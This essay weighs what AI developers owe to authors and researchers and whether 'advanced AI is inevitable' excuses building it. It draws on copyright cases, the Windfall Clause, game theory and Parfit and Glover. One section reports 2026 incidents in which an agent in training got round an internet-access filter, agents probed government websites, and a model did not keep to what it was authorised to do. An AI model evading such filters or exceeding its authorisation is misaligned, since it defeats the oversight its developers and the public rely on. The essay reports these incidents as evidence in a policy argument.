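In the 1940s an American egg-packing company took another man's egg-washing machine out of storage and used it about once a week for three years without asking. The owner hadn't been using it, so he lost almost nothing. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946), the Supreme Court of Washington still made the company pay him an amount based on the wages it had saved by not washing eggs by hand. This remedy is called restitution for unjust enrichment. A claimant who shows that someone gained at his expense, and that the gain was unjust, can recover the gain even if it exceeds his loss.

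Courts don't require restitution for every benefit. The Scottish judge Lord Dunedin observed in 1909 that a man who heats his house may also warm his neighbour's, but can't charge the neighbour for part of the coal. Unlike the egg company, which took the machine, the neighbour merely received the warmth. That distinction matters much more for restitution than for social debt.

AI training can resemble both learning from books and taking them. A student who reads a hundred novels and then writes her own owes their authors no royalties, because people who publish ideas can't expect to control what readers learn from them. Developers say that their models learn in much the same way. But a student normally buys her books or borrows them from a library, while a developer that downloads pirated copies takes them without permission.

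The American courts drew roughly this line in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, which requires no permission under American law. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than face a trial at which damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

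A second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,100 a book, or $2,900 after the lawyers' fees. Some 350 authors opted out, and Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that they hope to win more by suing separately. Bartz called the result a first step towards accountability for "breathtaking theft", while Anthropic emphasised the ruling that training is fair use.

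The payment is large for a copyright case, but it's less than 0.1% of what Anthropic was worth when it listed its shares. It also settles a claim about how Anthropic got the books, not about what Claude learned from them. Anthropic bought millions of other books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup held that this was fair use too. If he was right, a developer that buys a second-hand novel for $5 can train on it without paying the author.

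Morally, I would not treat that purchase as the end of the matter in every case, and neither would every judge. 

Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in a similar case two days after Alsup's decision, said that training without permission would often be illegal because a model could flood the market with work that competes with the original. If developers still owe a debt, it seems to come from that competition. An author whose ideas a model has absorbed is like the man heating his house, but an author whose readers now buy machine-made imitations of her books has lost something to the company that copied them.

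### Two disputes over unpublished research

In September 2026 two groups of researchers asked whether AI companies had benefited from work they had shared with the companies' own products.

The first dispute concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. On 7 September Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that the Euler equations, which ignore friction, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The next day OpenAI claimed a similar result for the harder Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. OpenAI's result would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

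Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, throughout the project. He questioned whether this material had helped OpenAI, but said he didn't know. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and the successful group used about 10,000 AI agents at once. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognises that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem. But it wrote that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Such data has personal details removed but may still contain the ideas.

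The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't author. Sam Altman says OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first and to make Buckmaster lead author of the rewrite. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that no independent party has tested either account.

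The second dispute began on 23 September, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about them. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, but he can't be sure and grants that "coincidences happen".

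Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports both accounts. Anthropic's denial is broader than OpenAI's because it covers all training on user conversations. But Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 to permit training on the conversations of consumers who allow it, so outsiders would need to see its training records to check the denial.

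If either company trained on these researchers' drafts, the egg washer is a good comparison. The company would have used something private for its own gain, and the researchers could claim credit and perhaps a share of any money. Their having clicked to accept the terms of service would be a weak defence. Vijay Keswani, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express in *Navier-Stokes problem* that the terms may permit such use even if the researcher did not knowingly consent to help a competing project.

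The law may not help researchers much. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) explains that a court might treat uploading a secret to a chatbot as giving up its secrecy. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas, and patents generally exclude mathematical formulas. Researchers would also struggle to prove what happened because the companies hold the evidence, so the companies should let an independent examiner check which conversations they used for training. Until someone has checked, it would be unfair to assume that either company took anything.

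Both companies owe some credit even if they are telling the whole truth. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that OpenAI's system used. OpenAI didn't take anything from them by using their published work, but in fairness it should cite them, as mathematicians who build on a published method are expected to do. Mestre's results, by contrast, were unpublished, so if Claude found the enzymes independently, Anthropic owes him no share of the discovery, though it should acknowledge his group's work now that it knows about it.

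### Credit, payment and shared gains

Credit is the easiest repayment and suits scientists best. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases of mathematics. But citations won't satisfy everyone. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports that Buckmaster says OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results wiped out whole research programmes, and that he now keeps his original ideas out of AI tools. If many researchers do the same, the companies will have made scientific cooperation harder.

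Payment works where somebody can identify the work and its owner, as in the *Bartz* settlement, but it works badly for the many people who wrote the rest of the web. If a developer divided $10 billion equally among a billion of them, each would get $10. Something they can share would be a more sensible way to repay such a large group.

The Windfall Clause is one way to do that. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a promise that AI companies would make in advance, while nobody knew which of them would become very rich. A company that signed would give away part of any profits that were very large compared with the world economy. Under their illustrative schedule, it would give away nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

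World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first two thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A company with $2.4 trillion in annual profits would pay:

- 1% of the $1.08 trillion between the thresholds, which is $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion

The total is about $251 billion, or just over a tenth of its profits. A company with $200 billion in profits would pay only $0.8 billion. The promise therefore costs companies little today, which might persuade them to sign. But it would repay almost nothing unless one of them became far more profitable than any company in history.

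A public wealth fund could start sooner. The state would acquire shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens, much as Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies worth studying if the technology disrupts the economy quickly. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

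In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman had described one way to pay for such a fund, in which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, that would be about $44 billion, or roughly $160 for each American adult. A Kenyan data worker or a French novelist would get nothing. A national fund can repay a country's taxpayers for the research they supported, but much of the work behind these systems came from people elsewhere. The Windfall Clause is therefore better suited to a debt owed to the whole world.

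None of these repayments would make a model safer. A developer could cite every mathematician, pay every author and endow a generous fund, and still release a model that helped somebody start an epidemic. A developer that trained its model only on text written by its own staff would owe outside authors nothing, but would have to be just as careful. A wealth fund could even make caution harder. Once millions of voters received a yearly dividend from AI companies, a government that wanted to delay a dangerous model would have to tell them their payments might fall.

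## Whether advanced AI is inevitable

A developer's power, the risks it imposes and its promises to humanity can each be grounds for demanding that it slow down or stop. The developer may answer that advanced AI is coming anyway. Whether that is true is a factual question, separate from the moral question of how much it would excuse.

Advanced AI here means systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The inevitability thesis holds that somebody will build such systems whatever certain people choose. Its defenders may be making any of five claims:

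- Somebody will build advanced AI eventually, perhaps centuries from now.
- Somebody will build it soon, within the next few years.
- It will take roughly the form that companies are pursuing now, which is general systems that work on their own and can replace people.
- It will come whatever any one developer does.
- It will come whatever all developers and governments do together.

In *There Is Only One Technology*, Miessler (2026) makes the "eventually" claim in its broadest form, that AI became inevitable once people had tied a chipped stone to a stick. He likes the idea because "it takes the guilt and blame out of the conversation". But the claim is very little help in deciding what anyone should do now, because even if somebody was always going to build advanced AI, it need not arrive in 2028, before anyone knows how to control it.

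### One company and all of them

People most often confuse the claim that no single developer can stop advanced AI with the claim that nobody can stop it, even by acting together. Suppose that only ten companies can build it, that all ten are trying, and that each has an independent 30% chance of succeeding within a decade (these figures are invented).

- The chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%.
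- If one company gives up, the chance that the other nine all fail is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. The chance that somebody succeeds is still about 96%.
- If all ten give up, the chance is zero.

Each company can say almost truthfully that its own choice makes no difference to whether advanced AI arrives, but the ten companies' choices together completely determine whether it does. The example may understate one company's influence, because a company that stops might persuade others to stop too, or overstate it, because its engineers might go to work for the other nine.

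Something similar happened with CFCs, the chemicals in old fridges and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. No manufacturer could have saved the ozone layer by giving them up alone, since its competitors would have sold more. In 1987 governments agreed to phase CFCs out, and the world has since stopped making nearly all of them.

### The case for a fixed path

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical limits and economic incentives lead humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

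They apply this to the form AI takes as well as to its arrival. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. So they expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but argue that nobody can stop full automation from happening eventually.

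Part of their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 such cases. The American sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

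Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that a list of cases shows only that multiple discovery is possible. Measuring how common it is also requires counting the discoveries that were made only once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. A later study of researchers who map the structure of proteins found a rate of 2.9%. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02%.

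Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea might go unpublished if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 3% a year it is 54%. So most ordinary ideas may still be unpublished 20 years after their discoverers drop them.

But Clancy finds that independent discovery is much more common when people know beforehand that an idea will be important, and several of the world's richest companies are openly pursuing advanced AI. His figures cast doubt on the general rule that inventions are inevitable, but they give little reason to think that AI would be delayed by 20 years if one company dropped out.

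Merton's own statement of the theory is conditional. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn their attention to the problem. Knowledge can't easily be taken back, but researchers' attention depends partly on what governments and investors fund. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart and developed different specialities. Clancy describes a Harvard mathematician who was stuck on a problem for 20 years, with nobody in America able to help, until he learned how much work Soviet scientists had done on such problems.

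Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, offered a better reason to expect a fixed path in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Countries compete for wealth and security, and those that adopt a powerful technology become richer or win wars. The rest must copy them or risk losing their independence. Over time the technology spreads, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

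Japan illustrates the process. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country built railways, factories and a modern army within a few decades, largely because its new leaders feared foreign domination. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states has generally made leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology. They also note that most countries rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, so their argument explains the spread of AI better than its invention.

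Dafoe thinks competition may leave people little choice over centuries and across the whole world, while people in one country still have plenty of choice over a decade. The competition he describes also favours technologies that make their users stronger, and an AI system that its developer can't control might make nobody stronger. A country that understood this would have no reason to race for it. But countries act on the advantage they expect, and they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

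### Drago's reply to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago compares the Mechanize essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that wants to build AI to serve individual people, so each side in this dispute is defending its own business.

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. They had no horses or oxen, but people could have pushed carts. His example shows that a society can leave a useful invention unused for centuries, but not that it can do so while competing against neighbours who use it. Wheeled transport came to Mexico after the Spanish conquest.

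Drago's best example is renewable energy. Mechanize argues that countries could restrict nuclear power only because they had coal, oil and gas to use instead, and that AI will have no such substitute. Drago replies that people can create one. Wind and solar power were once too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidised them until they could. He thinks the same might work for AI that helps people do their jobs, or for narrow systems like AlphaFold, though he admits he can't guarantee it. If he is right, advanced AI might be hard to avoid, but people could still influence what form it takes.

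Drago also says that the speed of recent progress came from choices. Google published the transformer when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began with donations from people who expected no profit, and many of its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. He concludes that general AI is now decades closer than it would otherwise have been. "Decades" seems too strong, because other researchers might have found something like the transformer within a few years. But these decisions plausibly brought general AI closer, and a few years could matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe.

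One of his arguments fails. He says that people who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything about it, yet Mechanize is recruiting. But an outcome can be inevitable because people are certain to work for it, as a harvest may be certain because farmers are certain to work. Barnett and colleagues also say they want to bring automation sooner, which gives them a reason to hire even if it is inevitable.

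Drago's objection that their theory is unfalsifiable is stronger. They say that nobody can forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but they can always explain away a technology that people do forgo by saying its advantage wasn't quick or overwhelming enough. They say roughly this about human cloning, which they think would take decades or even centuries to make a country more competitive. They may well be right about cloning, but a fair test of the theory would require estimating a technology's advantage before knowing whether people gave it up.

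Their examples of failed restraint also don't show that restraint would fail if all the main powers agreed to it. Catholic monarchs couldn't stop Protestants from printing, Britain couldn't stop people from smuggling its machine designs abroad, and the United States couldn't keep strong encryption to itself in the 1990s. In each case, one country or one side in a religious conflict tried to hold back something that others wanted.

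### Three technologies under restraint

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, collected examples of restraint in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She points out that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacteria kill about half a million people a year, so restraint can be a mistake. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken*, also from 2022, that such cases are more common than people think. People underestimate the number because hardly anyone remembers abandoned technologies.

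Scientists have mostly shown restraint in editing the genes of human embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it.

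This happened without a worldwide treaty. Restraint was fairly easy because parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their embryos instead of editing them, and because a country that edited embryos today would wait a generation for any advantage. Restraint may not last, since in 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was one of its backers.

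Nuclear weapons are a harder test because their military value is immediate and enormous. Barnett and colleagues cite them as proof that countries can't resist such a technology. Yet in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work towards a bomb and stopped.

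Several things made it possible for restraint to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although it had failed to prevent their invention. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and require plants that inspectors can often detect. The United States protected many of its allies and pressured those that considered building their own bombs. But the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their weapons, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

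Countries gave up biological weapons that they already had. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons. Germs are slow and hard to aim, and a country with nuclear weapons has less need of them. But the convention included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on germ weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

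Advanced AI is harder to restrain than embryo editing because it already earns money and may soon have military uses. Like nuclear weapons programmes, the largest training runs need resources that inspectors could look for, in this case huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But better methods may reduce the number of chips required far more than the amount of uranium in a bomb can be reduced. Developers could also cheat as the Soviet Union did, because a data centre that serves ordinary customers can be used to train a forbidden model.

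A ban on the most advanced AI would also have to bind the leading powers, which the nuclear treaty never did. These cases show that governments have sometimes restrained technologies of great military value. That is evidence against the claim that nobody could stop advanced AI even by acting together, though it doesn't show that a ban would work.

### Pauses and racing in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had paused the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, and that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing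 and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions show that a leading company can stop work without a legal requirement, even when its rivals continue. But one company's pause may change little. All three leading developers released new flagship models in November, and OpenAI's came out only a few weeks after the date it had planned for the shelved model.

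President Trump did not want to slow AI development. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His refusal makes an agreement between governments less likely for now, but it doesn't show whether such an agreement would work. It was a choice, and a different president or Congress could choose differently, as some members of Congress already want to. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

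The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that no single developer can stop advanced AI. They are much weaker evidence that everyone acting together could not stop it, since nobody has seriously tried a joint effort.

### Alexandr Wang's statement

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". In the same post he criticised as "lazy thinking" the view in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left (Anews, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026). The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

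Wang seems to expect superintelligence soon but to think people can still choose its form. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control if AI systems improve themselves without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him rejecting a "handover" of society to AI and calling for technology that gives everyone more agency. He thinks this probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

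Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that Wang didn't say whether Meta is on that path too. *The Future is for Everyone*, on Meta's website, strongly suggests that it is, telling readers that they will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". Wang's evidence of a different approach is that Meta delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants every developer to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of to build AI that improves itself. That division would suit Meta, which has billions of users, but it is still a real alternative to what Wang fears.

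His statement shows that someone directing one of the world's largest AI programmes doesn't regard the present course as the only one, though it can't show that the industry will change course.

### How the belief can make itself true

Merton, the sociologist of multiple discovery, also coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In a 1948 essay he imagined a sound bank that fails only because its customers come to believe it will and rush to withdraw their money.

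Belief in inevitability could work the same way. An engineer who has doubts about advanced AI may take a job building it because somebody else would fill the post. An investor may decide that the only question is which company to back, and a legislator may drop a bill that seems futile. Each of these decisions makes advanced AI a little more likely or brings it closer.

Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, complains that promises of imminent superintelligence draw money and talent away from other research. He also called the models of 2025 bad at maths. That criticism now looks outdated, but his point about money doesn't depend on it.

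Whether the belief changes the outcome depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or race, and the outcomes have these invented scores. If both pause, each scores 10. A company that races scores 4 whatever the other does, and a company that pauses alone scores 0. If p is the chance that the other company will pause, pausing is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 4. So a company should pause if p is above 0.4.

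If both companies put that chance at 30%, both will race, and each will see the other racing and conclude that it was right. If both put it at 60%, both will pause, even though the technology and the scores are the same.

Now suppose that racing while the other company pauses scores 12, because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then worth 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p, which is more than the 10p from pausing, whatever p is. Each company will race even if it is certain that the other will pause. Changing their beliefs about each other won't prevent this, so something has to change the scores, such as an enforced penalty. Companies are more likely to be in the first situation if they take the danger of extinction seriously, and in the second if they mostly see a market to win.

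The arrival of advanced AI wouldn't show which account was right, since both predict it. Better evidence would come from changing people's beliefs and seeing what they do. Researchers could give one randomly chosen group of engineers the best case for inevitability and another the best case against it, then compare how many would accept a job at a frontier developer. They could do the same with legislators and a bill to slow development. Company records might also show that managers cancelled a safety delay because they expected a rival to launch first, when the rival was nowhere near ready. If one company made a credible offer to pause and its competitors then changed their plans, that would also suggest that expectations had been driving the race. If people changed their minds about inevitability but went on hiring, investing and voting as before, the belief would have little effect on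 AI development.

So far there is more suspicion than evidence that the inevitability argument helps recruit people. Drago calls it Mechanize's most effective recruiting tactic, and the company's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. The invitation shows that the founders hope the argument will attract staff, but not that anyone took a job because of it.

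## Whether an act is excused if someone else would have done it

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He has largely kept to that view. In January 2026 he told the BBC that AI "would have been developed without me" and that he would make the same decisions again, according to The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’*. But in November he said that humanity might have been "better off never developing it", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

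These remarks are consistent, because something can be bad for the world even if no one person could have prevented it by staying away. Hinton calls his thought an excuse, but people more often say "somebody else would have done it" as a justification, to show that they did nothing wrong at all. This is the no-difference argument, and for a developer it runs:

1. If this developer did not build the system, somebody else would build the same one, with the same results.
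2. So building it makes nothing worse than it would otherwise have been.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes something worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. So the developer does nothing wrong by building it.

A milder version of the argument concludes only that building advanced AI is less wrong than it would otherwise be. For premise 1 to be true, advanced AI must come whatever any one developer does, and the substitute must arrive as soon and be as dangerous. Even if premise 1 is true, the argument still depends on premise 3.

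### Beans, bullets and brain devices

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 essay by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003), examines this defence, beginning with a scientist who develops chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do this research but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since somebody will always take those jobs too. Hardly anyone would accept it from them. But anyone who judges acts by their results still has to explain what is wrong with an act that changes nothing.

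Some people who say they make no difference mean that they make a very small one. Glover, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits return with uneasy consciences, and each takes one bean from every plate of 100 beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", even though every villager has again lost a whole lunch.

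Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. If a hundred bandits together take a villager's lunch, each takes a hundredth of it. Each bandit does this to a hundred villagers, so he takes one lunch in total, the same as the week before.

That answers a developer who says its part in the danger is too small to matter, but not one who says it has no effect at all. If one bandit had stayed at home, every villager would have kept a bean, but if premise 1 is true, a developer that abstains prevents no harm. Glover himself distinguishes harms that grow by degrees from all-or-nothing results like an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing.

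Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, has a case that fits premise 1 better. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. X and Y can each truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If premise 3 were true, neither would have done anything wrong, although together they killed him. Parfit thought this absurd. He concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

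Parfit then had to explain who belongs to the set. The man would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit defines the set as the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which leaves Astaire out. This definition also leaves Y out in a second story. X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully, and Y can save a stranger's life only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it. X alone could have saved the man by acting differently, so X alone has harmed him.

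Frontier developers are all building at once. If any one of their systems could cause the catastrophe, they are more like the two people who fired than like Y in the second story, whose position they would prefer. Y arrived after somebody else had made the harm certain, and had nothing to do with the poison.

Suppose instead that Y waits behind a wall and will shoot only if X loses his nerve. X shoots, so Y never does. There is now no second shot to form a set with X's, but it would be very odd if X were innocent because of Y, who did nothing.

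In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar story to attack the idea that people are to blame only for what they could have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) finds that idea behind everyday defences such as "I had no choice". Frankfurt imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if he seems about to decide against it. In the version taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will take over at the first sign of reluctance. Jones shows none and acts on his own decision, so the device stays idle. He could not have done otherwise, but he seems as much to blame as if Black had never existed.

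Philosophers still argue about this case. Uzquiano, in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, describes the reply that Jones had a small alternative, because he could have shown the sign that would have set off the device. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* denies that such stories should change the mind of anyone who thinks blame requires an alternative.

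Neither reply helps a developer. Jones could not avoid the act itself, but a developer can decline to build a system, even if a rival then builds it. The developer therefore has the alternative that Frankfurt's critics think blame requires.

Frankfurt thought that having no alternative excuses someone only when it is the reason he acted. This suggests asking any developer that cites its rivals whether it would build the system even if it knew that nobody else was going to. A company that wants the profits or the scientific glory probably would. In that case its rivals, like the device in Jones's brain, have nothing to do with why it acts.

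### What a consequentialist can reply

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can agree that X is a wicked man and still use premise 3 to decide what to do. One of Parfit's own cases supports this. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. Four people will do this whether or not a fifth joins them, and the fifth could instead save ten other people by herself. If she joins the four, she can claim a fifth of the rescue, or twenty lives, but no more miners will be saved and the ten will die. She should therefore save the ten.

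Glover is similarly suspicious of people whose only reason for refusing to take part is to keep their hands clean. He discusses the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's rule that a brave person takes no part in a lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover argues that people may well admire the character of someone who lives by that rule, but that this is different from thinking he chose rightly, especially if others suffer because he refused.

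Glover also doesn't think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question must describe the act fully. For the weapons scientist, it becomes "What if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise have taken it?" There would be just as many weapons as before.

The consequentialist reply is convincing when refusing would leave other people worse off, as the ten would die if the fifth rescuer insisted on joining the four. It is much less convincing when only the agent stands to gain. If a rival would build the same system with the same results, the public gains nothing from this company building it, and only the company's shareholders and staff benefit. If only results matter, their gain could be enough to make building it right. But by the same reasoning, a hired killer should take a job if he needs the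 money more than the man who would otherwise do it, and most people would give up premise 3 before accepting that.

Consequentialists can avoid this conclusion by considering what people could do together. Parfit argues that someone may do the best thing he can alone and still not do what he ought. If his group could have done better, and he could have persuaded it to, he should have done so. So even a developer that cares only about results has to ask whether it could get its rivals to stop too.

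### Eighty million lives

Glover thought that the better way to answer the weapons scientist was to deny that his choice changes nothing. "Somebody else would do it" is rarely certain, and when the stakes are high a small doubt can be worth a great many lives. Here is an invented example:

- If the developer builds the system, it will certainly exist. If the developer abstains, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds it.
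- Whoever builds it, the system has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people.
- If nobody builds it, it kills nobody.

If the developer builds, the expected number of deaths is 10% of 8 billion, or 800 million. If it abstains, the number is 90% of that, or 720 million. Abstaining therefore saves 80 million lives in expectation, even though the system will probably exist anyway.

In general, abstaining saves

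(1 − r) × q × N

lives, where r is the chance that a rival steps in, q is the chance that the system kills everyone, and N is the number of people. If r is 99% instead of 90%, abstaining saves 8 million lives. If the chance of catastrophe is also only one in a thousand, it saves 80,000.

Parfit disagrees with people who think it foolish to act on such small chances. He says a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore the same chance of killing a million. The loss from abstaining may also look small by comparison. If abstaining destroyed a company worth $1 trillion, the loss would be $12,500 for each of the 80 million lives.

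The example leaves out any good that the system might do. If the system would also cure diseases, abstaining removes a tenth of the expected cures along with a tenth of the danger. So the 90% chance of replacement doesn't determine whether to build. If the system would do more harm than good on balance, abstaining is better whenever the chance of replacement is below 100%, though its advantage shrinks as that chance rises. The developer still has to show that the system is worth its risks, just as it would if it had no rivals.

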